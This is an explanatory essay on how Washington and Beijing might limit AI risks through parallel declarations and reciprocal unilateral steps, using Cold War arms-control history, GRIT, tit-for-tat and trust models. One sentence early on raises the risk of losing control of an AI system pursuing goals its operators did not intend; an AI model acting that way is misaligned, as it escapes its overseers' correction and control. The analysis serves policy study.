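# Reciprocal unilateral measures and parallel declarations in US–China AI risk reduction

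## What forms can restraint between Washington and Beijing take?

Reciprocal unilateral measures and parallel declarations let rival governments limit a shared danger without signing a joint agreement. In a reciprocal unilateral measure, one government takes a step on its own and invites the other to match it. In parallel declarations, each government states the same commitment in its own name. The United States and the Soviet Union used both during the Cold War, mainly for nuclear weapons. Some analysts now propose similar methods for artificial intelligence (AI), a field in which the United States and China are both leaders and fierce competitors.

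The United States and China compete in AI but face some of the same dangers from it. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) suggest starting with models that help attackers break into computer systems, models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build, and models whose errors could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. A criminal or terrorist group with a capable model threatens both countries, whichever of them built it. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander see this as the turning point for efforts to restart official talks. Both countries also face the risk of losing control of an AI system that pursues something its operators did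 not intend. In military command, especially nuclear command, a false alarm or a bad recommendation from a machine could start a war that neither side wants. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" along with new strength.

Formal agreement is still hard to reach. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper for the American government laboratory Sandia, Camp and Bachman (2025) cite commercial rivalry and the two governments' disagreements over the role of the United Nations and the values that AI rules should express. The United States is also reluctant to create any new international body. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council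 in September 2026 that governments should avoid creating structures that could constrain innovation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

Bargaining is also difficult because many of the obvious concessions have commercial value, which leaves the two governments rather little to trade. China's models are almost all open source, so anyone can download and modify them, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to treat American pressure on this point as a disguised attempt to hold back Chinese industry. They also do not think Washington can currently offer Chinese institutions its strongest models, even for defence against hackers.

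### Four forms and four questions

A *joint text* is a single document that both governments negotiate and publish as shared. It may be a legally binding treaty or something looser, such as a summit communiqué. In *Arms Control without Treaties?*, Bunn and Holloway (1998) observe that the looser kind often reads more like a joint report than a contract.

*Parallel declarations* are separate statements, one from each government, with the same or nearly the same content. The governments may have agreed on the wording beforehand, or one may have found the other's statement acceptable and repeated it.

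In a *coordinated unilateral pledge*, one government consults the other, then makes a promise in its own name about its own conduct, expecting a similar promise in return. The second promise can use different words and cover different equipment. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, count this freedom as an advantage of parallel steps, since states with different forces or practices can each fit a measure to their own circumstances. This flexibility also matters for AI, where a single rule against publishing powerful models would restrict Chinese developers, who publish nearly all of theirs, far more than an American company that already keeps its best model closed.

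A *reciprocal unilateral measure* is something a government does, without a prior agreement, to invite a matching action. Bunn and Holloway insist on "actions (not just words)". Bidgood and Revill use a broader category, the unilateral initiative, which includes declaratory as well as operational steps and need not be meant to draw a response. The narrower definition is more useful for comparing forms of restraint because words and actions fail in different ways. A government can abandon a stated policy without any visible change, whereas moving a missile out of its base is a physical change.

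Four questions separate the forms.

| Form | One text or two? | Did the sides negotiate the wording? | Is each promise conditional on the other's? | Words or actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint text | One | Yes | Usually, since the text sets out what each side owes | Words, which may require actions |
| Parallel declarations | Two, alike or nearly so | Sometimes | Usually not | Words |
| Coordinated unilateral pledge | One from each government, if the second arrives | They consult, but each writes its own | It can be; at the least, each side expects the other's | Words about one's own conduct |
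| Reciprocal unilateral measure | None needed, though an announcement is common | No | The first step is not; its continuation may be | Actions |

Conditionality is the hardest of the four to judge from a published text. Two governments can agree on wording that each would have honoured anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander take this view of the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. In their view, neither country's policy depended on the other's acceptance, and the two sides had negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Conversely, a pledge that looks unconditional may come with a private understanding that it lapses if the other side defects.

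The forms also differ in how firmly they bind a government. In Bunn and Holloway's comparison, a treaty creates a legal obligation and an informal declaration creates a political one. For reciprocal unilateral measures, they list only "Expectation? Understanding?" Bidgood and Revill point out that a government acting alone has no guarantee of a response, usually has no agreed way to check what the other side does, and can reverse itself as quickly as it acted.

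### Mixed cases and readouts

Real cases often fit more than one row of the table. In 1963, after talks about weapons in space, Washington and Moscow made what Bunn and Holloway call "unilateral but identical declarations" in support of a UN resolution against putting weapons of mass destruction into orbit. The two statements were hardly independent. The removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba and American missiles from Turkey after the crisis of 1962 looked from outside like a pair of separate actions, but under a secret, unwritten deal the American withdrawal depended on the Soviet one. In most of the cases that ended in cooperation, according to Bunn and Holloway, the two sides had discussed the matter before either moved. A "unilateral" step is therefore one that a state takes in its own name, possibly after talks with the other side.

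Summit diplomacy adds another hybrid, the *readout*, which is a government's own published account of a meeting that the other side does not sign. Two readouts that contain the same sentence work much like parallel declarations, and the matching wording suggests that officials compared drafts. If only one readout mentions a commitment, the reader has one government's report of an agreement, which the other government can tacitly accept or allow to lapse without contradicting anyone.

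An official's spoken remark is weaker still. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Such a remark doesn't commit Beijing to any wording in Chinese and leaves Washington very little to quote back to it.

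### "Frontier AI" and "super intelligence"

Each of the four forms has to specify what it limits, and two terms make that difficult. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. A promise about frontier models therefore needs a date or a measurable threshold if both sides are to apply it to the same systems.

The second, more recent difficulty is terminology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Chinese texts keep "AI". The legal scope is unchanged. SI covers whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system, including a modest forecasting program, that makes predictions,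 recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans.

In the technology industry, however, "superintelligence", usually written as one word, typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Giella also found agencies using both "SI" and "AI" on the same web pages. Accounts of diplomacy mix the terms too. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) uses "AI" in its headline but quotes Bessent, speaking about the Shenzhen meeting, referring to military decisions made by "SI".

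The two terms refer to the same technology for now, but that may change. The order also starts work on a new statutory definition of SI, and Congress could adopt one that is narrower or broader than the current definition of AI. Separate statements let each government keep its own term and leave the ambiguity unresolved, whereas drafters of a joint text would have to choose one term or write a definition that covers both.

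### One commitment in four forms

Take the commitment that humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons. None of the wording that follows comes from either government.

A joint text might read: "The United States and China will each ensure that a human being makes every decision to use a nuclear weapon. Neither will allow an AI system to order such use. Once a year, each will describe to the other how it keeps this commitment." Suppose the United States later fields software that recommends nuclear targets within seconds, and an officer only has to confirm them. Beijing could argue that this violates the first sentence because a person who confirms a machine's choice has not made a decision. Washington would reply that confirming the choice is itself a decision. They would at least be arguing about wording both had accepted. The third sentence leaves less room for argument, because a year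 without a briefing would clearly be a breach, and the other side could cite it when suspending its own briefings.

Parallel declarations could use similar wording but set different standards. The American one might say, "It is the policy of the United States that human beings make every decision to use nuclear weapons," and the Chinese one, "China holds that humans must always control the decision to use nuclear weapons." "Make" is stricter than "control", so if China adopted targeting software that conflicted only with the American wording, Washington could not accuse it of breaking a commitment. Each government could accuse the other only of departing from the policy the other had declared. If they had agreed the wording in private, either could also accuse the other of bad faith, but it would have to disclose confidential talks to prove it.

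Small differences in how the 2024 commitment is phrased can change what it covers. MacCarthy and Schonander quote it as a commitment to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Camp and Bachman describe it as an agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems, which would cover many functions beyond the decision to use the weapons, perhaps including guidance and maintenance.

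In a coordinated unilateral pledge, one government would commit first. After discussions with Chinese officials, the US president might announce: "The United States will not connect any AI system to its nuclear forces in a way that lets the system order a launch. We have discussed this with China and expect to hear a commitment from Beijing." Three weeks later China might answer, "China will keep trained personnel in charge at every stage of its nuclear command." These promises differ, and each side could hold the other only to what the other said. If the United States built a system that drafted launch orders for a human to send, it would arguably keep its pledge, but China might break its own by building the same system.

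If China never responded, Washington could complain that it had expected a response, but it could not accuse Beijing of breaking a promise, because Beijing would have made none. But if the president had added "for as long as China maintains a similar commitment", Chinese silence or a Chinese reversal would release the United States from its commitment, and Beijing could hardly call the American withdrawal a breach.

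A reciprocal unilateral measure would require the American military to do something. It might take a program that ranks launch options out of its command centres, after which the president would say, "We have taken this software out of service. We invite China to take a step of its own choosing." If the program returned a year later, Beijing could call that a reversal and draw conclusions about American intentions, but it could not accuse Washington of breaking a promise, because the statement makes none about the future. If China did nothing, Washington could say only that China had passed up an invitation. Beijing's only serious accusation would be that the announcement was false and the program had never been removed.

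That accusation would be difficult to rebut. Bunn and Holloway illustrate the form with one side taking 200 warheads off its missiles and storing them in a way that assures the other side of the removal. Deleted software leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph, so the United States would have to arrange a demonstration itself, which Bidgood and Revill call "demonstrative verification". Chinese officers would then have to believe they were seeing the real command system, not a copy prepared for visitors. If they were unconvinced and Beijing made no move, Washington would take another step anyway under GRIT, Charles Osgood's strategy of graduated conciliatory steps, but would wait under tit-for-tat, which calls for cooperation only in return for cooperation.

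## How are GRIT and tit-for-tat supposed to work?

GRIT and tit-for-tat differ on how to respond to an unanswered step because they start from different situations. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, designed GRIT for two governments already deep in an arms race. Tit-for-tat comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It assumes two players starting their first round with no history of conflict.

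### Osgood's arms race in reverse

Osgood sketched his strategy in *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (1959). The name GRIT comes from the initials of a paper title, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960). *An alternative to war or surrender* (1962) is the book-length version.

Osgood saw the arms race as a spiral. In October 1961 he told Tocsin, a Harvard student group concerned with disarmament, that every Cold War move produced "a corresponding military reaction and a psychological mirror image", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). One side builds missiles because it feels threatened. The other takes the missiles as proof of aggressive plans and builds its own, which the first side takes as proof of the same. The spiral can continue even if neither government wants a war.

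Osgood hoped that governments that react so quickly to hostile steps might react to friendly ones too. His evidence was a Soviet gesture over a downed American RB-47 spy plane and President Kennedy's repeated assurance that U-2 flights had stopped. Afterwards, he said, the "editorial images" of both countries changed markedly. This is thin evidence, since newspapers can soften their tone while war plans stay the same, but it indicates that Osgood wanted to begin with each side's picture of the other.

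Osgood thought negotiation had stalled because each government waited for the other to concede first. Both had also tried unilateral gestures, with little success. In *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961), he attributed this to how the gestures were made. They were isolated acts, often little more than propaganda, and the governments gave no advance notice and did not say what reply they wanted. His rules address these faults one by one.

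The rules exist in slightly different versions. In 1960, the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm quoted six criteria from 1959 in his essay for *Arms Control*, a special issue of the American journal *Daedalus*. In 1987, *Clinton St. Quarterly* printed six rules from the 1962 book. Osgood gave the withdrawal of some foreign bases as one example of an initiative, so suppose Washington had decided in 1961 to close one overseas bomber base.

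The closure would begin with a public announcement that named the base and the date, explained that the closure was part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and indicated what kind of Soviet step would count as a reply. Osgood wanted allies and neutral countries to hear this as well as Moscow. He also wanted the field, place and timing of the step to be unpredictable until the announcement, presumably so that the Soviet government could not prepare a dismissal.

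In the announcement, Washington would invite a Soviet reply but not demand one. If it insisted on a Soviet promise first, the initiative would become one more offer in the stalled negotiations. Washington would close the base on the announced date, whatever Moscow said in the meantime. Osgood expected each side to misread the other's words until actions made them clear, so postponing the closure could be worse than never announcing it.

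None of this required the United States to give up its deterrent. Under Osgood's 1959 criteria, a step should put the side taking it at a clear military disadvantage, "yet not cripplingly so", and should not increase the enemy's threat to the American heartland. The United States could give up the bomber base while keeping the forces that guaranteed retaliation. The Committees of Correspondence, a peace group that also advocated unilateral action, wanted to reject deterrence altogether and saw the destruction of thermonuclear weapons as an immediate opportunity. Its 1960 working paper appeared in The Harvard Crimson's *Unilateral Steps Toward Disarmament*. Fromm, another advocate, thought Osgood's heartland criterion was an ideal that no government could fully meet, because any cut in one side's offensive power gives the other some relative advantage.

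The next step should come from a different field. Osgood's list included cultural, scientific, economic, political and legal initiatives as well as disarmament, and he wanted them spread across different parts of the world. Variety limits how much a government can lose in any one field. It may also make the series fairer. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the same issue of Daedalus that a single narrow measure often favours one side too much to be acceptable, whereas the biases in a larger package tend to cancel out. The biases in a varied series could also cancel out over time.

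A government should take riskier steps only as the other side reciprocates, but it should keep taking steps for "a considerable time period" even if it gets no immediate reply or a crisis breaks out elsewhere. If Moscow ignored the closure of the base, Washington would still take another step, but one about as small as the first. Osgood also required sincerity, because allies and enemies would soon notice its absence. He described the process as "more like courtship than marriage", with each party watching the other and either one free to lead.

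He assumed that if a government kept up its initiatives for long enough, public opinion inside and outside the rival country would force its leaders to reciprocate. This is probably the weakest part of the scheme, because a government that controls its own press can keep most of its citizens from hearing about an initiative, leaving only foreign opinion to put pressure on its leaders.

### Does it depend on goodwill?

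Critics doubted from the start that such a policy was safe. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who soon became Kennedy's science adviser, wrote in his foreword to the Daedalus issue that the Western allies probably could not halt the arms race safely by unilateral actions. In his essay, Fromm conceded that each small step carried a real risk, but argued that it was not a crippling one and was far smaller than the risk of letting the arms race continue. He also complained that sceptics argued from what the Soviet Union might do and neglected what it would probably do. The Harvard Crimson reported that Osgood told the Harvard students the American government spent far less on thinking up initiatives than on paying experts to predict their failure.

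The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz (1965), a sympathiser, thought the strategy rested on several doubtful assumptions. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, he wrote that its advocates expected the American and Soviet systems to converge, although peaceful coexistence might just as easily sharpen the rivalry. They expected rational replies from officials who were under stress and whose positions had hardened over years of Cold War. They overlooked workers in arms factories, who would fear for their jobs and had often been among the more hawkish groups in American society. They also assumed that altruism was as strong a motive as self-interest.

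In an essay published five years earlier, Schelling had already answered the last of these points. The United States and the Soviet Union had a common interest in avoiding a war that began with a false alarm or a panic, and this interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". He suspected that the two sides would understand each other better if they openly admitted their distrust. Arms control might then consist of something that one side does, or stops doing, and continues only as long as the other side matches it. Schelling thought that much of this restraint already existed. For example, patrolling bombers kept to certain lines, and neither side jammed the other's military communications.

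His argument does not help with the arms workers. Restraint without a written agreement also requires each side to work out what the other is doing and why, whereas parties to a written agreement can disagree about its purpose as long as the terms are clear. Schelling imagined the United States moving its missiles to submarines because submarines would survive a surprise attack and so would not need to fire first. Moscow might not see the reason, or realise that Washington expected it to do the same. He therefore favoured simple, all-or-nothing limits. Two rivals could more easily stick to a halt in all nuclear tests than to one that depended on the size and altitude of each explosion. He was not sure that the American bureaucracy and Congress could hold to a coherent policy, let alone convey it to a suspicious enemy, but he thought they should try.

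Horowitz instead wanted the governments to negotiate directly first, on limited matters such as accidental war and the spread of nuclear weapons, because unilateral initiatives were "more feasible when a climate of bilateral negotiations obtains". Bunn and Holloway later observed that the two sides had usually talked before either acted, which fits his view better than the idea of a bold first step without prior talks.

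### Tit-for-tat and the weight of the future

Game theorists typically model the kind of conditional restraint that Schelling described as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both sides simultaneously choose between restraint and defection, which here means taking advantage of the other side. The usual payoffs are as follows.

| | The rival shows restraint | The rival defects |
|---|---|---|
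| **A government shows restraint** | 3 for each | 0 for the government, 5 for the rival |
| **A government defects** | 5 for the government, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

In a single round, a side scores more by defecting, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. But if both sides reason this way and defect, each gets 1, when both could have gotten 3 by cooperating.

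Repeating the game changes each side's incentives because each can respond to what the other has done. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which specialists submitted programs to play the repeated game against each other. The winner was tit-for-tat, which opens with restraint and then copies the other player's last move. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton worked out when players who follow tit-for-tat have no reason to switch to another strategy.

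The result depends on how much the players care about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a point that arrives one round from now. It is lower when leaders are impatient or think the contest may end soon, for instance because they expect a decisive technical lead.

Suppose that one government follows tit-for-tat and its rival is considering permanent defection. Lasting restraint would give the rival 3 in every round, with a total value of 3/(1 − δ). Defection would give it 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that restraint is at least as good when

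3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

The rival could also defect once, then return to restraint and accept one round of retaliation. It would gain 2 points in the first round, scoring 5 instead of 3, and lose 3 points in the second, scoring 0 instead of 3. From the third round on, its payoffs would be the same as if it had never defected. Restraint is the better choice only if 3δ ≥ 2, so δ must be at least 2/3. A single defection is harder to deter because the rival soon gets back to mutual restraint. Tit-for-tat has to deter both kinds of defection, so it requires the higher value of δ.

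Tit-for-tat needs no announcement, because a rival can infer the rule after watching a few moves. Its biggest difference from GRIT is that it begins with restraint. If two governments are already defecting, which is roughly the situation Osgood faced, and they then adopt tit-for-tat, each will copy the other's hostility indefinitely and collect 1 point a round.

The same payoffs show why he wanted governments to persist. If two tit-for-tat players are stuck in mutual defection and one makes a single conciliatory move, the other copies it in the next round, but by then the first has gone back to its rule and copies the other's earlier defection. They then keep taking turns exploiting each other. If the first player instead makes two conciliatory moves in a row, both show restraint from the second round onward. The first player loses 1 point in the first round and gains 2 extra points in each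 later round, so the initiative is worthwhile whenever δ is at least 1/3. Against a rival that always defects, each further conciliatory move loses another point.

### Slow detection and honest mistakes

So far each side has seen every defection at once. Suppose instead that cheating stays hidden for k rounds. The cheat now collects 5 points in each of those rounds before the payoff drops to 1, and restraint is worthwhile only if

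3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ, which means δᵏ ≥ 1/2.

| Rounds before the other side notices | Lowest discount factor that deters permanent cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

If a round lasts three months and inspectors need a year to find a violation, leaders must value next quarter's payoff at 84% or more of this quarter's. If finding a violation takes twelve rounds, the figure rises to 94%, which leaves little room for impatience or for doubt that the contest will continue. GRIT makes the initiator's own steps easier to observe, because the government announces them and has good reason to make them visible, but it does not make the rival's secret actions easier to observe.

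Mistakes can also disrupt cooperation, as when a commander disobeys orders or an analyst misreads an exercise as an attack. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, just as the first returns to cooperating. They then take turns defecting, with the defector scoring 5 and the other player 0, so each averages 2.5 points per round. A second mistake can restore cooperation, but it is equally likely to lead to mutual defection, which lasts until another mistake occurs.

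If mistakes are rare and equally likely on either side, the players eventually spend half their time alternating, a quarter in mutual restraint and a quarter in mutual defection. The average payoff is

½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Two players who chose by tossing a coin would do just as well as two tit-for-tat players who sometimes make mistakes. The error rate hardly matters, because rarer mistakes lengthen the periods of cooperation and the periods of retaliation in the same proportion.

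The remedy is to leave some defections unpunished. In 1992 the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund ran a computer simulation in which 100 strategies competed and the successful ones spread. Strategies close to permanent defection did best at first. A near-copy of tit-for-tat then took over, until a more forgiving version, "generous tit-for-tat", displaced it. Generous tit-for-tat answers a defection with cooperation about 30% of the time, according to the textbook Frozen Evolution. Sigmund's advice, as Discover reported it, was to be neither too tolerant nor too intolerant.

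A short calculation gives almost the same figure. Suppose the future counts nearly as much as the present, and a player forgives a defection with probability q. A rival who defects once gains 2 points, then loses 3 in the next round if the player retaliates, so the expected loss is 3(1 − q). This loss is at least as large as the gain if q is no more than 1/3. When q is 1/3, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before the players return to restraint. More forgiveness would end feuds sooner, but it would make deliberate cheating profitable.

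Osgood's rule that initiatives should continue through a crisis is similarly generous, but it sets no fixed limit like one-third. A government that follows it must judge when its patience has begun to invite exploitation.

### How much trust does a first step need?

All these calculations assume that each government knows what the other wants. The political scientist Andrew Kydd dropped that assumption. In his model, a rival may be either a security seeker, which prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other side, or an expansionist, which prefers to exploit. Each side knows its own preferences but has to guess at the other's. Kydd defines trust as the probability that the other side is a security seeker.

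Take a security seeker that values mutual restraint at 4, exploiting its rival at 3, mutual rivalry at 2 and being exploited at 0. Let t be the probability that the rival is trustworthy, and assume that a trustworthy rival will show restraint and a hostile one will not. Restraint is then worth 4t on average, and defection is worth 3t + 2(1 − t). Restraint is the better choice when

4t ≥ 3t + 2(1 − t), which means t ≥ 2/3.

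Two security seekers may therefore end up as rivals simply because each puts the chance that the other is trustworthy at only 60%.

Now suppose that being exploited is less disastrous, worth 1.5 points, with the other payoffs unchanged. Restraint is then worth 4t + 1.5(1 − t), and the level of trust it requires falls to 1/3. Osgood's rule about deterrence has this effect. A government that keeps its retaliatory forces and gives up one bomber base has little to lose if its rival takes advantage, so it can act on much weaker trust.

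A safe step reveals little, because an expansionist government could also close one base to lull its rival. Suppose Washington puts the chance that Moscow is trustworthy at one in three, and Moscow then takes a step that every trustworthy government would take but that 80% of hostile ones would take too. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, Washington's estimate rises from 33% to only 38%. If the step would set back an expansionist's plans so much that only 20% of hostile governments would take it, the estimate would rise to 71%, enough for restraint even with the original payoffs. The second step is a *costly signal*, an act that reveals intentions because a hostile government would lose too much by taking it.

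A long run of small steps builds less trust than the calculation implies. Seven small steps would bring trust to 70% if each were independent evidence, but a government prepared to fake the first would probably fake the other six. Osgood's requirement that the steps grow is therefore important, because at some point an expansionist has to give up something it wants.

Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, doubt that any cooperative step is safe enough for well-meaning states to take but too risky for hostile states to imitate. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) calls this the "Goldilocks problem". Kydd's answer was to have the two sides interact twice, with smaller stakes the first time.

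The payoffs above show how this works. Let α be the size of the first-round stakes relative to those of the second, and let an expansionist value exploitation at 4 and mutual restraint at 3. By exploiting at once, it gains α(2 − t) on average compared with feigning restraint. By feigning restraint, it can exploit a trustworthy rival in the second round, which is worth an extra 2t. It will show its hand early if the first amount is at least as large as the second. For a security seeker, restraint in the first round has an expected cost of α(2 − 3t), and it brings 2t later if the other side turns out to be trustworthy too. Both conditions hold when

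2t/(2 − t) ≤ α ≤ 2t/(2 − 3t).

The upper limit applies only when t is below 2/3. Above that level, a security seeker would accept the risk at any stakes.

The second fraction is always larger than the first, so some suitable step exists however low trust is. This is Kydd's reply to the offensive realists. But the range can be very narrow. When t is 1/3, the first-round stakes must be between 40% and 67% of the second-round stakes. When t is 1/10, they must be between 10.5% and 11.8%, and it is hard to imagine a government judging its rival's fears and ambitions that precisely.

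### What happened in the laboratory?

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model by having people play a two-round version with payoffs slightly different from those used here. As Kydd had predicted, well-meaning players identified one another best when the first-round stakes were intermediate, but the effect was much smaller than in the model. Even the clearest cooperative moves left players quite uncertain about their partners, and pairs of well-meaning players still often ended up competing. Low initial trust also reduced cooperation substantially, although in theory players could have compensated by starting with smaller stakes. The narrow range of workable stakes at low levels of trust may be part of the reason, but Yoder and Haynes suggest a psychological explanation, that people discount signals which ought to persuade them.

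The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on GRIT itself. In one, 48 women and 48 men played against a simulated opponent. In the first block of ten trials, the opponent cooperated half the time. In the second, it either continued as before or switched to a GRIT strategy, in which it announced conciliatory moves, carried them out and sometimes retaliated. In the third, it cooperated on every trial, whichever strategy it had used earlier. Some subjects chose before the opponent, some after it and some at the same time.

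Subjects who had faced GRIT cooperated more in the second block, whatever the order of play. This included those who chose second and could have exploited a conciliatory move that the opponent had already made. A government responding to a unilateral initiative is in the same position. The difference lasted into the third block, when both groups faced an opponent that always cooperated, so it must have come from what had happened earlier.

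The experiment cannot separate the effect of GRIT's announcements from the effect of the conduct that followed, because the GRIT opponent both communicated and followed a different pattern of moves from the control condition. Each of the six combinations of strategy and order also had only about 16 people, if the groups were equal.

Another experiment tested how retaliation before conciliation affects later cooperation. Subjects could penalize an opponent, which retaliated to different degrees before it began making honest promises to cooperate. At first, subjects whose penalties had been matched cooperated more than those who had received fixed penalties of 20 or 5 points. The difference soon faded, probably because the opponent did nothing when subjects exploited its promises. Subjects who had faced no retaliation did not cooperate significantly less than those whose penalties had been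 matched. The results give some support to Osgood's combination of conciliation and firmness, but they don't establish how much firmness a government needs.

Lindskold's subjects were mostly university students playing for small stakes against a simulated opponent whose moves they could see after every trial. They had no generals or voters to answer to, and the game lasted minutes. A national leader may wait months for a reply to an initiative and find that advisers disagree about whether the rival has replied.

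## When was restraint without a treaty answered, and when was it not?

Even decades later, historians can find it hard to tell whether a government was responding to its rival or doing what it would have done anyway. President John F. Kennedy's speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, the episode that advocates of GRIT cite most often, presents this difficulty.

### Kennedy's speech and the cuts of 1964

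Kennedy asked Americans to rethink their relations with the Soviet Union and promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. "We will not be the first to resume," he said, adding that the pledge was no substitute for a binding treaty (Council on Foreign Relations, *John F. Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" Speech*). The pledge covered only the atmosphere and lapsed if any other state tested there. *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Matthew Bunn, 2023) describes it more broadly, as a unilateral halt to American testing until a treaty could be reached. The United States gave up little by making the pledge, because neither country had exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since late 1962.

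The Soviet Union responded quickly. It stopped jamming Voice of America so that its citizens could hear the speech, and Pravda and Izvestia printed the full text. According to Bunn, the Soviet government also held off testing, though it made no formal promise to do so. Clinton St. Quarterly recounted that Khrushchev ordered strategic bomber production halted five days after the speech. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. On 25 July they and Britain agreed on the text of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bars nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space.

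Each side could check the other's restraint from outside, because an explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive dust that other countries can collect. Small underground explosions are harder to identify because they can be mistaken for earthquakes. Khrushchev had offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil, but Washington wanted seven, and the treaty did not cover underground testing. After the signing, Moscow withdrew even that offer, according to ACDA, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, so the thaw did not extend to letting foreign inspectors into the country.

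The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called these months the "Kennedy experiment" and read them as a test of the psychological theory of tension reduction. In his view, the initiatives worked but stalled in the autumn, partly because they had worked too well. Moscow began to offer steps of its own, so Washington had to respond or let the mood worsen, and it risked losing control of the process. Allies objected, West Germany most bitterly. The administration also thought hopes at home were too high, and with an election a year away it seemed to want no further accommodation.

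Another explanation is that the Soviet response came mostly from events before the speech. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and negotiators had been working on a test ban for eight years. The JFK Library notes that Kennedy used the same speech to announce that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already agreed to hold talks on a comprehensive ban. The Soviet Union had accepted the idea of a hotline in April. Khrushchev had been moving his forces from bombers to missiles for years, so even the bomber order may have been something he already wanted and was glad to present as a reply.

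The timetable of that summer therefore cannot show that Kennedy's pledge produced the treaty. Without the speech, it is harder to explain why the Soviet Union stopped the jamming and printed the text, or why Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that it was the greatest speech by any president since Roosevelt. Etzioni's theory predicts that such changes of mood come first, but mood is also the easiest thing for a government to change.

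It is also doubtful that Kennedy was following Osgood. Matthew Bunn wrote in a 2013 Belfer Center blog post, *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions*, that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. In a 2020 article, Sarah Bidgood traced the book to two boxes of Kennedy's papers, one of which lists a copy sent by a Harvey Sanford of Ann Arbor, Michigan, but this does not prove that Kennedy read it. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. If Bundy was right, the episode is weak evidence about GRIT, whose main feature is a planned series of steps.

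Bunn objects that Etzioni overlooked the steps that continued under President Lyndon Johnson. The best documented concerned fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium that make nuclear explosions possible. In January 1964 Johnson announced that the United States would cut its output of enriched uranium by a quarter and shut four plutonium reactors. He then wrote to Khrushchev asking whether Moscow would do something similar.

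The messages between Johnson and Khrushchev show how two governments can arrange a parallel step. In February, Johnson suggested that the United States might accept inspection of closed plants. According to the notes in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, the Soviet reply ignored this, and when an American official pointed that out, Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin said that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament". On 9 March, Johnson proposed a joint announcement. Khrushchev was slow to respond, so on 17 April Johnson told him that he would make his own statement three days later, and asked whether he could mention parallel Soviet action.

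Khrushchev agreed, and wrote in *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson* that Moscow would make its own declaration on the same day. It would stop building two large plutonium reactors and produce less uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium. He could not yet say how much less, because he meant to set the amount by reference to NATO countries' total production and knew nothing of French plans. He called the method "mutual example" and suggested using it to withdraw troops from the two German states, provided that West Germany did not enlarge its army to fill the gap.

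On 20 April both leaders spoke. Johnson's new cut, together with earlier reductions, would lower American plutonium production by 20% and enriched uranium production by 40%, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Congress received the news well. The Chinese government said that the United States had deceived the Soviet Union.

Khrushchev wrote that he was making his declaration because the two sides had agreed in principle on parallel action, so in this case the letters establish a connection that the chronology of 1963 cannot. They also show that the cut was modest. Khrushchev told Johnson that it was not a disarmament measure, which under Dobrynin's rule meant no inspection, and neither side could confirm from the announcements that the other had cut anything. At a press conference that month, Johnson called the materials "unneeded". Still, the two announcements achieved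 within three months a small, unverifiable part of what American presidents since Eisenhower had sought through a treaty ending all production of fissile material. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* (2010) records their repeated failure to get one.

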